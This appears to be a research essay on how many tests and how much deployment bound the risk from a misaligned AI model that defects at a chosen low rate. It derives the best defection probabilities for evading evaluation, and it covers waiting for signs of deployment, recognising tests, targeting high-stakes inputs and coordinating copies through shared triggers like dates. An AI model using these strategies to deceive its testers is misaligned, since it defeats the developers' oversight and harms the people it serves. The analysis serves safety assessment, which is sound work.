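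Testers may also excuse a defection, because a well-meaning model makes mistakes too. If the company tolerates one insecure answer in 1,000 tests, the misaligned assistant's best p rises by about 60%, to 0.0016. It then passes the tests 52% of the time and, if it passes, introduces about 16 holes.

Misbehaviour that no test could reveal is a harder problem. Kovařík and colleagues add a third action, *pretend*, which serves the misaligned model's aims as well as possible without any risk of detection. Pretending looks the same as complying to the evaluator but serves the model's aims better, so the model never complies. The value of pretending replaces u in the formula above. With 1,000 tests and 10,000 uses, the model never openly defects if pretending is worth even a thousandth of an open defection. It passes every test and pretends in every use, which is worth as much to it as ten open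 defections. If complying were its only alternative to defecting, it could expect an average of 3.7. The harm from pretending occurs on every use, rather than at random or at chosen times.

For this reason, Kovařík and colleagues warn against concluding from the simpler model that enough tests can make the harm as small as the developer likes. Chen and colleagues call the assumption that testers can judge every action "potentially critical". They think it is plausible for a task such as proving a mathematical conjecture, where a correct proof is easy to verify, but questionable for valuable work that involves long-term planning. For such work, limiting what the model can affect may help more. In one of Fudenberg and Liang's examples, an AI that can single out only 1% of patients can cause at most 1% of patients to get the wrong treatment.

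### If the model does not optimise in advance

The formulas also assume that the model works out its best policy before the first test and then follows it. This requires it to know roughly how many tests it faces and, if one success is enough, how many uses will follow. Developers need not reveal either number. Suppose a model that gains from every defection thinks 100 tests and 10,000 tests are equally likely. Its best p is then about 1%, almost exactly what it would choose if it were sure of 100. To have much chance of passing 10,000 tests, it would need a p so low that it would gain little from deployment. If there are 10,000 tests, the developer is therefore practically certain to catch it. Keeping the number of tests secret raises the overall chance of catching this model from 63% to 82%.

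*Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (2026) bears on whether current models could carry out such a policy. It found that the best models could keep to very low rates specified in the prompt, but missed the target rate when they had to derive it themselves and had neither a source of randomness nor a hint to generate one.

A model that decides afresh in each episode may also settle on a bad policy. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) shows that such a model would have no reason to change the best advance plan. Worse policies can also meet that condition. Suppose a model defects on every input and faces at least two tests. Complying in the first test gains it nothing, because it would still defect in the second and get caught. It therefore has no reason to change its policy, even though that policy never gets it deployed.

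The trap depends on causal decision theory, under which the model compares its policy with "comply now, defect every other time". *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) points out that a player may have had no way to choose that combination before the game started. Under evidential decision theory the model would escape the trap, because any p strictly between 0 and 1 gives it some chance of being deployed and defecting. The trap would help a developer, since a model caught in it fails the first test, but the developer could not rely on a model being caught.

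Selection, rather than the model's own reasoning, might determine p. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of weeds that came to resemble crops because farmers pulled up the ones that did not. Similarly, a developer that discards every model that defects in testing will tend to keep those with a low p. But this selection favours a p of zero, because it rewards passing the tests and does not reward defecting in deployment. A model would end up near 1/(m + 1) only if it had goals of its own that defecting in deployment served, or if training rewarded those defections.

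A low rate of defection in tests can also come from the model's mistakes. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* considers a deceptive model that behaves well whenever it recognises adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make the model misbehave. Even a model that is very good at this will probably misjudge its situation occasionally. If it does so rarely enough, the search will probably not find an input that distinguishes it from a harmless model, even though it is more likely to do something catastrophic. In that case the rate in tests reflects how often the model is fooled, rather than a choice it made with the number of tests in mind, and is weak evidence of how often it would defect once deployed.

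It is hard to tell these origins apart by looking at the pattern of failures. In a 2025 study of reasoning models, Anthropic divides their errors into bias, where a model is consistently wrong, and variance, where it is inconsistent. A model that deliberately defected with a fixed low probability would look inconsistent, even though its policy was the same every time. An assessor therefore cannot conclude that failures are accidents just because they are scattered.

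## What a cut in use buys at each choice of probability

Suppose a misaligned model has passed 1,000 tests and the developer plans to use it 10,000 times. Cutting this to 1,000 or 100 uses lowers the risk by an amount that depends on p, the model's probability of misbehaving on each use, and on whether the model's policy already takes the cut into account. If it does, the cut is *anticipated* and may raise p; an *unanticipated* cut leaves p unchanged.

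The table gives the chance of at least one defection in deployment, calculated here from the values of p derived above rather than taken from published results. The top three rows assume that the model cannot tell tests from deployment and has passed all 1,000 tests. The bottom two rows, included for comparison, do not depend on the tests.

| What the model wants | Cut anticipated? | 10,000 uses | 1,000 uses | 100 uses |
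|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one defection | No | 91% | 21% | 2.4% |
| At least one defection | Yes | 91% | 50% | 9.1% |
| As many defections as possible | Makes no difference | nearly 100% (10 expected) | 63% (1 expected) | 9.5% (0.1 expected) |
| Exactly one defection, no tests | Yes | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| A timed failure, with memory | Makes no difference | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A model that needs one success and expects 10,000 uses sets p at 0.00024. If the developer cuts use and the model hasn't allowed for this, p stays the same, and the cut has the same effect as it would on a machine that fails at random about once in 4,200 uses. The first tenfold cut reduces the risk by a factor of only 4.3, because the expected number of defections started at 2.4. The second tenfold cut reduces it by a factor of nine.

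If the model anticipates a cut from 1,000 uses to 100, it raises p from 0.00069 to 0.00095. This makes each remaining use riskier, which cancels part of the benefit. But p never rises above 1/1,001, its value for a single use, so once there are far fewer uses than tests, anticipated cuts reduce the risk almost in proportion. For example, a cut from 100 uses to ten lowers the risk from 9.1% to 1%.

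For a model that gains from every defection, the best p is 1/1,001 however much use it expects. Each tenfold cut in use therefore reduces the expected number of defections tenfold, but the first cut still leaves a 63% chance of at least one defection.

If a model's goal is exactly one defection and it faces no tests, its best p is 1/n. When it anticipates a cut to a tenth of the uses, it raises p tenfold, so the expected number of defections stays at one and the cut achieves nothing. Two successive unanticipated cuts of this size would reduce the risk from 63% to 9.5% and then 1%. Anticipated cuts fail here because there are no tests, not because the model aims for only one defection. If it first had to pass m = 1,000 tests, its best p would be 1/(m + n). The tests would limit how far p could rise as n fell, so anticipated cuts would reduce the risk from 60% to 39% and then 8.7%.

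None of these cuts affects the timed failure, which needs only one use.

### The same cuts, judged before the tests

The table describes a model that has already passed the tests. If a developer plans the cut before testing, the model is also more likely to fail them, because a model that raises p to make up for fewer uses raises it in the tests too. The model whose goal is one defection passes 79% of the time if it expects 10,000 uses, 50% if it expects 1,000, and 39% if it expects 100. Its chance of passing and then defecting is 72%, 25% and 3.5% respectively.

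If the model does not anticipate the cuts, it still passes 79% of the time, and the chance that it passes and then defects is 72%, 17% and 1.9%. At 1,000 uses, anticipating the cuts raises that chance by 8 percentage points, and raises the chance that a model that has already passed will defect by 29 points.

A model that is wrong about n has a lower chance of passing the tests and then defecting, because the p that maximizes this chance depends on n. But if the model does pass, its mistake can make defection more likely. Suppose it expected 100 uses, chose a p of 0.00095 and passed the tests. If the developer then expands to 10,000 uses, the model is practically certain to defect at least once, compared with a 91% chance for a model that expected 10,000 from the start. A low risk estimate for a small pilot is therefore a poor guide to the risk after a later expansion, even if the model's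 weights stay the same.

### How a model could know how much use to expect

A stateless model cannot count its uses, so any idea it has of n must come from its weights or the present input. Kovařík and colleagues divide situational awareness into a model's general understanding of its training, testing and deployment, and a particular copy's ability to tell which of these it is in now. A model needs only the general understanding to anticipate a cut in use. It could know that its developer runs about 1,000 tests and then serves 10,000 requests without being able to tell whether the present request is a test.

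Kovařík and colleagues note that developers train current AIs on a large fraction of the internet, and that some AIs can also access it directly. They worry that a model might recognise a benchmark, but the same material includes launch announcements, usage figures and company policies on restricted release. The policy a model learns in training could therefore reflect the usual amount of use for a model of its kind. It could not reflect a developer's decision to restrict access after training ended, unless something in the input revealed that decision.

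A model could find clues that its use has been cut. The standing instructions before each request might describe a pilot for five hospitals. The model might have a tool that only the company's own staff can use, or it might search the web and find the announcement of its own limited release. A stateless model can work out p afresh in each episode, so it doesn't need to remember the clue as long as every input contains one. If the clue appears only in deployed inputs, it also reveals that testing is over, which is a more serious problem. The developer can avoid that by putting the same clue in the tests, but the model will then anticipate the cut.

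Repetition has a similar effect. If a company restricts each new model in the same way, later models will have accounts of the practice in their training data and may learn to predict it.

A model that only suspects a cut raises p much less than one that knows about it, because the possibility of heavy use keeps p low. Suppose the model wants one defection and thinks 1,000 uses and 10,000 uses are equally likely. Its best p is then about 0.0003. If the true number is 1,000 and the model has passed the tests, it defects at least once with probability 26%. This is much closer to the 21% if it hadn't anticipated the cut than to the 50% if it had known. A developer that leaves the amount of use uncertain therefore keeps most of the benefit of a cut.

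All of this assumes that the model optimises well. In the experiments on low-probability actions, models often missed the target rate when they had to derive it themselves, so a real model might respond to an anticipated cut only roughly or not at all. A cautious assessor can use the figures for an anticipated cut.

### Almost the same risk as a random fault

For the model that wants one success and anticipates the amount of use, the risk after passing has a simple formula. Its best p satisfies (1 − p)^n = m/(m + n), and the left side is the chance that it never defects in deployment. The chance of at least one defection is therefore

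n/(m + n)

This is the share of deployed uses among all the planned episodes. With 1,000 tests and 10,000 uses, it is 10,000 out of 11,000.

Statisticians have a nearly identical formula for random failures. In the eighteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given that it has risen every day so far. His answer, the *rule of succession*, applies to any repeated trial with a fixed but unknown probability p of failure. If every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand, then after m trials without a failure, the next trial fails with probability 1/(m + 2).

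*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) calls this type of estimate common in safety applications. In one of its examples, engineers re-enact a rare traffic situation 1,000 times on a test track. If all 1,000 trials had no failures, the rule would give a failure probability of 1/1,002. A strategic model that gains from every defection would choose to defect with probability 1/1,001.

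The rule extends to n further trials in three steps:

- Averaged over all values of p from 0 to 1, the chance of m clean trials, (1 − p)^m, is 1/(m + 1).
- By the same calculation, the chance of m + n clean trials is 1/(m + n + 1).
- Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that n more trials are clean once m have been: (m + 1)/(m + n + 1).

What remains is the chance of at least one failure:

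n/(m + n + 1)

After 1,000 clean trials, that is 90.9% for 10,000 uses, 50.0% for 1,000 uses and 9.1% for 100 uses. To one decimal place, the figures are the same for the strategic model that anticipates the cut.

A different way of representing ignorance removes the extra 1. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) consider software that has run for a time t₀ without failing. For an observer with no prior knowledge of the failure rate, the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). The risk of failure is therefore t/(t₀ + t), which is n/(m + n) with hours in place of episodes. After 1,000 hours without failure, the software has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. The target for aircraft is often less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an observer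 relying on testing alone would have to see a billion hours without failure to have even odds of a billion more.

The formulas resemble each other because both calculations start from the chance of passing m trials and then failing at least once in the next n, which is (1 − p)^m − (1 − p)^(m+n). Laplace averages this over all values of p and divides by the average chance of passing. The strategic model picks the p that maximizes it. With these powers, the average and the maximum happen to lead to nearly the same fraction.

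### Why the causes still matter

In Laplace's calculation, p is a fact about the system that the assessor does not know. The 50% chance of a failure in 1,000 uses is an average over faults that would almost certainly appear in those uses and faults that almost certainly would not. In the strategic case, p is a single number, 0.00069, which the model chose by taking the tests and uses into account.

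The two therefore respond differently to an unannounced cut. The rule of succession gives a 50% risk for 1,000 uses whether or not the cut was announced, because an announcement doesn't affect a fault. The strategic model was expecting 10,000 uses, so its risk is only 21%.

Clean uses in deployment also affect the two risks differently. Suppose the developer plans 10,000 uses after 1,000 clean tests. For a random fault of unknown rate, the chance of a failure in the first 5,000 uses is 83%. If those uses are clean, the chance for the remaining 5,000 falls to 45%, because high failure rates have become less plausible. For a misaligned model with p at 0.00024, the chance is 70% for the first 5,000 uses and still 70% for the rest. However, clean uses make it less likely that the model is misaligned, if the developer would have noticed a defection. If the odds were even before the tests, the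 probability of misalignment is 44% after the tests and 19% after 5,000 further clean uses.

The difference is greatest when the system may have no fault. Suppose an assessor gives even odds that a program has no fault, and otherwise treats every failure rate as equally likely. Averaged over those rates, a faulty program has a 1 in 1,001 chance of passing 1,000 tests. If the program passes them all, the probability that it has a fault falls to 1/1,002, and the chance of a failure in the next 1,000 uses is 0.05%.

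Now suppose a model is as likely to be misaligned as not. If misaligned, it wants one success and expects 1,000 uses. The misaligned version passes the tests half the time, so a clean record lowers the probability of misalignment only to one third. The chance of a defection in 1,000 uses is then 17%, more than 300 times the figure for the program. Tests quickly expose most rates between 0 and 1, including the fixed 1% rate in the naïve safety case, and a strategic model would avoid them.

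An assessor who used the rule of succession because it looked neutral would therefore badly underestimate the risk from a strategic model. Reliability engineers reached the same conclusion without considering strategic models. In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) warn that treating all failure rates as equally likely only seems cautious. This assumption implies an average failure rate of 50% before testing, but confidence then rises very fast with each clean trial.

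In their alternative, the assessor supplies only one number, the probability that the system has no fault. They then look for the assumption about faulty systems that gives the worst prediction after a clean record, and prove that it assigns all faulty systems the same failure rate. This rate is somewhere in the middle, because the tests would have exposed a fault with a very high rate, and one with a very low rate would do little harm later.

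A strategic model would choose a value of p close to the one that gives the worst-case risk. With even odds of a fault and as many uses as tests, the method of Strigini and Povyakalo gives a worst-case risk of 17.2%. A model whose goal is one success produces a risk of 16.7%, and one that gains from every defection produces 17.0%. Both risks are slightly below the worst case because the models choose p based on their prospects before the tests, while the bound concerns only systems that have passed. The bound covers any fixed p, so an assessor can use it without knowing the model's goal. It does not cover a timed failure, which leaves the risk at 50%.

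The reliability researchers Bishop and Bloomfield derived a bound that matches the choice of a model that gains from every defection. If software starts with N faults and engineers remove them as they appear, the expected failure rate after a usage time t is at most N/(et), where e is about 2.718. For one fault and 1,000 tests, that is 3.7 failures per 10,000 uses. The strategic coding assistant also introduced an average of 3.7 security holes over 10,000 uses, counting the cases in which it failed the tests. The random fault most like a strategic model without memory is therefore the worst one that could plausibly have survived the tests, rather than a typical one.

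### The ratio of uses to tests

In both the strategic and the random case, the risk n/(m + n) depends only on the number of uses per test, n/m, as dividing the top and bottom by m shows. The risk is 91% with ten uses per test, 50% with one, and 9.1% with one use for every ten tests. To bring it to 1%, the developer would need 99 tests for every use. For a model that gains from every defection, the expected number of defections is almost exactly n/m.

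Running ten times as many tests therefore reduces the risk as much as cutting uses to a tenth, as long as the extra tests look like deployment and the model takes both numbers into account.

Medicine has a similar rule for events that have not happened yet, called the *rule of three*. If an event has not occurred in m trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 3/m. An event with that probability would go unseen in m trials only about 5% of the time. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications, and gives it for samples of more than 30. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that drug regulators require the rule for side effects that never appeared in trials. Because the rule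 gives an upper limit, it can make some of these effects look more frequent than they are, as the paper notes.

After 1,000 clean tests, the limit on p is 3 in 1,000, which allows an expected three defections at most in 1,000 uses. The rule requires p to be the same in testing and deployment, but p can come from either chance or a decision. A model that strategically sets p to pass the tests will choose a value below the limit, such as 1/1,001 or 0.00024. The rule therefore gives a quick upper estimate of 3n/m for the expected number of defections, without assuming anything about the model's goals.

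The ratio of uses to tests is very high in ordinary commercial use, because deployed models answer far more queries than testers can run. At a million uses per test, a tenfold cut in use lowers n/(m + n) by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. Cuts in use substantially reduce the chance of at least one defection only when they bring the number of uses close to the number of tests.

At high ratios, evidence that the model is not misaligned is more valuable. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) expresses the chance of surviving n uses as the probability that the software has no faults plus the probability that it has faults but none causes a failure. The first probability does not depend on n, while the second shrinks as n grows. For deliberate defections, an aligned model corresponds to fault-free software. The risk therefore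 cannot exceed the probability that the model is misaligned, however many uses there are, and reducing use helps only if the model is misaligned.

Rushby and his co-authors use this to explain how regulators can approve an aircraft after about 1,000 test flights when the whole fleet may make 100 million flights or more. They argue that the first approval needs to cover only the early period, perhaps six months with a few aircraft. If that goes well, the flights from that period are added to the evidence for approving a larger fleet for the next six months.

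In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate how fast such an expansion can go for self-driving vehicles. If the developer starts 90% confident that the vehicles have no dangerous design fault, a clean record supports about 94% confidence that five times as much further operation will be safe. When new vehicles enter service at a constant rate, the growing fleet reaches that amount of operation sooner, so one clean year supports the next year and a half rather than the next five. Opening a second factory shortens the period further.

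A developer could expand access to an AI model in the same way. The worst-case calculation applies whether the model chose p or chance produced it, provided that p stays the same and the developer would notice a defection. But gradual expansion does not change the total risk of reaching 10,000 uses. If the coding assistant has even odds of being misaligned, and would want one success, the chance of a defection in those 10,000 uses is 40% after the tests, whether the developer takes a week or five years to reach them. Going slowly helps if the developer can survive the first defection and stop before the next.

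The ratio should count only tests that are informative about the remaining uses. The episodes have to be independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that if runs may be correlated and the system is sure to have some fault, a growing record without failures can eventually lower confidence. The tests also have to match the remaining uses. If a company withdraws its coding assistant from the public but keeps it for confidential government work, the kind of input changes as well as the amount, and most of the company's tests may cover the kind it dropped.

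*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) addresses this problem for self-driving cars, such as when a car with a clean record from autumn and winter starts driving in spring and summer. The assessor has to state a probability that the new conditions are no more dangerous than the old ones. For a model that may be misaligned, the assessor would have to estimate the probability that the model defects no more often on the remaining inputs than on the tested ones.

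## Clues and common triggers that break the likeness to chance

The comparison with chance has so far assumed that every input looks alike to the model and that its copies choose independently. But real inputs differ, and even a model without memory can base its choice on anything in the current input. It may find a clue that testing is over or that an occasion is valuable. It may also act on a detail that many copies see at once, such as the date. Each of these changes what reducing use achieves.

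### Signs of testing and signs of deployment

Chen and colleagues study clues with a model they call "truth-or-nothing". In each episode, the AI sees either proof of where it is or nothing informative. A test contains proof that it is a test with probability t, and a deployed use contains proof that it is real with probability d. A misaligned AI complies when it sees proof of a test and defects when it sees proof of deployment. Its only remaining choice is p, the probability that it defects when it sees no proof.

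For a model that gains from every deployed defection and is indifferent between complying and staying undeployed, their solution becomes

p = 1 − m/((m + 1)(1 − d)) + t/((m + 1)(1 − t))

or the nearer of 0 and 1 if the formula gives a number outside that range. Without any signs, this is the familiar 1/(m + 1). The table applies the formula to 1,000 tests and 10,000 uses.

| Tests with proof | Deployed uses with proof | Best p without proof | Chance of passing | Defections if it passes |
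|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.001 | 37% | 10 |
| None | 1 in 2,000 | 0.0005 | 61% | 10 |
| None | 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 100% | 10 |
| None | 1 in 100 | 0 | 100% | 100 |
| 90% | None | 0.01 | 37% | 100 |
| 99.95% | None | 1 | 61% | 10,000 |

If one deployed use in 1,000 contains proof that it is not a test, the AI does best by waiting for that proof. It passes every test and still defects about ten times, so a clean record gives no evidence either way, however many tests are run. Kovařík and colleagues, who retell the model, describe this as waiting for a "green flag". They reason that if deployed inputs usually contain a sign of deployment, an input without one is probably a test. The table shows that waiting can also be best when signs are rare, because many tests make defecting without proof so risky that even an occasional safe opportunity is better.

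A model that would rather stay undeployed than comply needs proof to appear more often, because it loses something each time it complies while waiting. If it gains nine times as much from a defection as it loses by complying (R = 9), it has to defect in at least a tenth of its deployed uses to break even. Waiting for proof is therefore worthwhile only if slightly more than one deployed use in ten contains it. If proof is rarer than that, long testing still catches the model.

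The last two rows show the opposite case, in which the model can recognise some of the tests. If it recognises 90% of them, it behaves as if only the other 100 existed, and defects ten times as often. If it expects less than one unrecognisable test in the whole series, it defects whenever it sees no sign of a test. Kovařík and colleagues call this waiting for a "yellow flag". The developer can still catch such a model, since any test without a sign exposes it. But the ratio of uses to tests should include only the tests that the model does not recognise.

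Recognising tests does not require much sophistication. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment with digital organisms. The researchers wanted to prevent fast replication and checked for it in particular episodes, and the organisms evolved to replicate fast in all the others. Language models can also reason about whether they are being tested. In an early case, Claude 3.7 took a biology test, having read that a high score would prevent its deployment. It planned some wrong answers, then decided that this was probably a test of ethical behaviour and submitted correct ones.

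### Less use can help where tests do not

Suppose that one deployed use in 1,000 contains proof of deployment, that no test does, and that a misaligned model defects only when it sees the proof. It is almost certain to see the proof at least once in 10,000 uses, but the chance falls to 63% in 1,000 uses and 9.5% in 100. Because a misaligned model would pass every test, passing doesn't change the probability that the model is misaligned. If that probability is 50%, the overall risk of defection is about 50% over 10,000 uses and 4.8% over 100.

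Reducing use therefore works about as well as it does against a random fault, even though the tests are worthless. The randomness now comes from whether the sign appears, which the model cannot influence. Anticipating the reduction does not help the model either. If it needs only one success, it could raise its chance of succeeding in deployment by also defecting without proof that it is deployed. But with 1,000 tests, it would lose at least as much by failing them as it would gain, however many uses it expects.

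The model's lack of memory contributes nothing to this benefit, because a model with perfect memory that waited for the same sign would pose the same risk. Reduced use helps only if the sign is rare. If every deployed request contains a customer's real account number and no test does, the model can defect on the first use, and cutting use from 10,000 requests to 100 does not prevent that.

### When every sign also occurs in the tests

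A developer can restore the value of testing by making sure that no signal is unique to deployment. Chen and colleagues prove this in Proposition 3, which allows any number of signals, of any accuracy, and allows the signals in one episode to depend on those in earlier ones. Every signal must have at least a fixed minimum probability of appearing in each test, whatever has happened before. If the developer deploys only models with a clean record, enough tests will then almost certainly expose a misaligned model.

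The proof assumes that the model would rather stay undeployed than comply. If it complied above its break-even rate, R/(R + 1), after every signal, it would do worse than if it stayed undeployed. So after at least one signal, it must defect with probability 1/(R + 1) or more. That signal keeps appearing in the tests, and the model eventually defects after it.

The developer may need many tests, however. With R = 9, the model defects at least 10% of the time after some signal. If all inputs look alike, 29 tests give the developer a 95% chance of catching it. If the signal appears in only one test in 1,000, the developer may need 30,000. The proof does not cover a model that is indifferent to complying, because such a model has no minimum rate of defection. It can reduce its probability of defecting as the number of tests grows, as in the case without signals.

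Unreliable clues also help a model, though less than proof does. Suppose each episode looks either like a test or like deployment, and the appearance is right 80% of the time. In Chen and colleagues' solution for this case, the model complies whenever the episode looks like a test and defects only sometimes when it looks like deployment. With R = 9 and 100 tests, it would defect in 14% of deployed uses and 3.5% of tests. Its chance of passing is 3%, compared with about 1 in 100,000 without clues. With 1,000 tests, the chance is below one in a billion.

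A developer would have to plant convincing signs of deployment in the tests. Makers of antivirus software already do something similar with decoy machines called honeypots, and virus writers try to make viruses that can tell these from genuine targets. Kovařík and colleagues describe the result as an arms race. They consider it an open question whether more capable AI will make realistic tests easier to build more quickly than it makes them easier to detect.

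### Choosing the occasion by its stakes

A stateless model can choose to defect when the input looks important, even though it can't choose to defect on its hundredth use. Suppose 10 of 1,000 uses are high-stakes, and the model defects with probability 0.1 in each of those and never in the others. It then averages one defection per 1,000 uses, the same as a model that defects with probability 0.001 in every use. The chance of at least one defection is also similar, at 65% compared with 63%.

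The two models respond differently to selective cuts. Removing all 990 low-stakes uses reduces total use a hundredfold but leaves the risk from the selective model at 65%. If the developer instead removes nine of the ten high-stakes uses, total use falls by less than 1% and that risk falls to 10%. Only a cut that ignores the stakes has about the same effect on both models. If each use has a one in ten chance of being kept, the risk from either model falls to just under 10%.

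If only nine of the 1,000 tests were high-stakes, a strategic model would defect on high-stakes inputs with probability 0.1, since 1/(9 + 1) = 0.1. The other 991 tests would not restrain it. If a high-stakes defection is worth even slightly more to the model than any other, it does best by defecting only on high-stakes inputs. These are as rare in the tests as in deployment, so defecting on them gains the model more for the same risk of getting caught.

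The developer could therefore test more high-stakes inputs, where a defection would gain the model most, but the tests also have to cover low-stakes inputs. If all 1,000 tests used high-stakes inputs, the best p for those inputs would be 1/1,001, and the ten high-stakes uses would carry a risk of only 1%. But the model could then defect freely in the 990 low-stakes uses, because no test resembled them.

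Restricting release may leave the riskiest use in place. Withdrawing the coding assistant from the public would eliminate most of its use, but the company also hopes to use it to help train future AIs, and the training of its successors might matter most to a misaligned model's goals.

Some evidence suggests that models' choices follow relative payoffs. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had six language models play a game in which one player wants to match the other's choice and the other wants to avoid a match. In theory, the matching player should choose each action half the time, even if the prize for one match increases, because a predictable player is easy to exploit. When that prize was four times as large as in the symmetric version, all six models, reasoning step by step, chose the corresponding action in at least 95% of their replies. Multiplying every prize by ten had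 little effect. The prizes were hypothetical, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a model would act when the stakes are real. But it suggests that when an action's relative payoff is larger, models choose it more predictably as well as more often.

### Copies that act on the same trigger

Suppose a developer runs a model 100 times a day for ten days, and each copy defects with probability 0.001. If the copies decide independently, the chance of at least one defection is 63%. Now suppose every copy sees the date and applies the same fixed rule, which picks out one date in 1,000 for defection. All the copies on a given day then make the same decision. The chance of any defection during the ten days falls to 1%, but if the rule picks out one of those days, all 100 of that day's copies defect.

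| Use | Chance of any defection, independent draws | Chance of any defection, one shared draw a day | Defections on a bad day with a shared draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 a day for ten days | 63% | 1% | 100 |
| 10 a day for ten days | 9.5% | 1% | 10 |
| 100 a day for one day | 9.5% | 0.1% | 100 |

With a shared draw, running fewer copies a day limits how many defections happen at once but doesn't lower the chance of one. Running the model on fewer days does lower that chance. The expected number of defections is the same with shared and independent draws (one in the first row and 0.1 in each of the others), so an assessor who looks only at that number would miss the difference.

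Reliability engineers call this problem *common-cause failure*. One event, such as a flood, disables both a pump and its backup, although each would rarely fail on its own. Simultaneous failures are worse for an AI developer than scattered ones in at least one respect, because a developer who expands use gradually can't stop after the first defection if the first hundred occur on the same day.

A strategic model would also have no reason to keep the daily probability at 0.001. If the developer runs all 1,000 tests on one day, they share a single random draw, so they restrain the model no more than one test would. Its best probability is then 1/2 per day. It passes the tests half the time, and when it passes, it defects on about half of all deployed days, 100 times on each. Over ten days of deployment, it will almost certainly defect on at least one.

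A shared draw in effect gives the copies a common plan, which separate draws cannot do. Chen and colleagues likewise note that correlated signals let an AI infer what its other instances did or will do, and so evade detection for longer. Testers can prevent this by varying the trigger. If the 1,000 tests carry 1,000 different dates, the model's best probability falls back to 1/1,001 per date. Some of those dates must lie in the future, because otherwise any date later than all the test dates would prove deployment, and the model could wait for one.

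Copies may also share triggers other than dates, such as a news event, a software update or standing instructions from the developer. The simplest case is an identical input, which gets essentially the same output each time if the software always takes the most probable text. Fixing the *seed*, the number that starts the software's random draws, can have the same effect. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026), a study of strategic games, gave language models identical prompts ten times, and the models called with a fixed seed repeated their answers.

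Suppose 10,000 uses consist of 100 different inputs, each sent 100 times, and the model always gives the same answer to the same input. If each input has a one in 1,000 chance of triggering a defection, the chance of at least one defection is 9.5%, whereas with 10,000 independent draws it would be nearly certain. Removing repeats does not lower the 9.5% chance, but removing half of the distinct inputs nearly halves it. Likewise, running each of ten test prompts 100 times gives only as much information as ten tests.

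Models' answers to repeated inputs vary little, even at ordinary settings. The models that Shadarevian and colleagues checked gave the same answer to an identical prompt 88% to 97% of the time. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to answer survey questions as a described person. It gave the same answer in all 50 calls for 57% of the combinations of person and question. Such consistency is weak evidence about rare defections, because a model that independently defected with probability 0.001 on each call would also give 50 identical answers 95% of the time.

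### Whether models can hold a steady rate

Misbehavior also resembles chance only if the model can act at the rate it has chosen. The March 2026 study *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* found that some frontier models can keep to a requested low rate but do poorly at working out the rate themselves. Broader research on how models sample from stated distributions suggests that they struggle to keep to a rate without help.

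Foster tested this separately from the game by telling the same six models to choose one of two letters with a stated probability from 1% to 99%, in a new conversation each time. None reliably matched the stated probability on its own. When the probabilities were unequal, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the more likely letter every time. GPT-6 Luna chose the less likely letter in 6 of 960 replies, whereas exact sampling would have given about 166. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, an open-weight model that answered without reasoning, erred in the other direction, choosing a letter 56% of the time when its stated probability was 1%.

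A misaligned model that rounds a small probability down to zero never defects, and one that overshoots fails the tests. But this difficulty largely disappeared when Foster gave the models a tool that returns random numbers. The three commercial models then chose the less likely letter 179, 178 and 168 times out of 960. An agent that can run code already has such a tool, so a developer should not rely on a model's poor sampling.

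Jang and colleagues show that a model can describe a distribution correctly but fail to sample from it. When they asked GPT-4o to choose between two options with probabilities of 70% and 30%, it gave the same answer in all 200 calls. When they asked it in a single call to describe the distribution, it gave the correct probabilities. In three model families, the versions trained to follow instructions sampled worse on average than their base models. In a fourth, the error grew with each further stage of training.

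*Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) shows that training can also improve sampling in a small open model. When told that a coin lands heads with probability 0.005, the model gave heads a probability of 0.678. After about an hour of training on many stated distributions, on one processor, it gave heads 0.041, which is much closer but still about eight times the stated probability. Larger models without this training sampled no better than the small one on unfamiliar types of distribution.

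Arabi and colleagues explain why very low rates are hard to train. The training compares outputs in groups of 64. An outcome with a target probability of 0.001 is usually absent from a group, and even one appearance makes it look too frequent. If the reward depended only on whether the outcome was too rare or too frequent, its rate would therefore settle near 1.1%, about ten times the target. To avoid this, they made the reward also depend on the size of the error. A developer who trains a model for other purposes would have no reason to do the same, so ordinary training seems unlikely to produce an accurate rate of one in 1,000.

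The strongest model in the study by Shadarevian and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra, also rarely randomised. They gave it identical prompts at points in card games where perfect play requires a random mix of moves, and its answer varied at only 9% of those points. But it had little reason to randomise, since an opponent who exploited its predictability there would gain only about 0.02 chips per deal. A misaligned model that faced realistic tests would have a much stronger reason, because any fixed choice would gain it nothing.

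### Unsteady rates and the value of a cut

Behaviour that looks random across many inputs may be fixed for each one. In his game, Foster varied the wording of the prompt in ways that should not matter, such as which letter stood for which action. Some models chose each action about half the time overall only because they preferred whichever action came first, and Foster had put each one first equally often.

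Deliberate defections could follow the same pattern, with the model certain to defect on a few inputs and certain to comply on the rest. The chance would then come from which inputs arrive. Reducing use would still lower the risk as it does for random faults, provided that the inputs keep changing and those left after the reduction are typical. The calculation by Jones and colleagues covers this case when every query's probability is set to 0 or 1.

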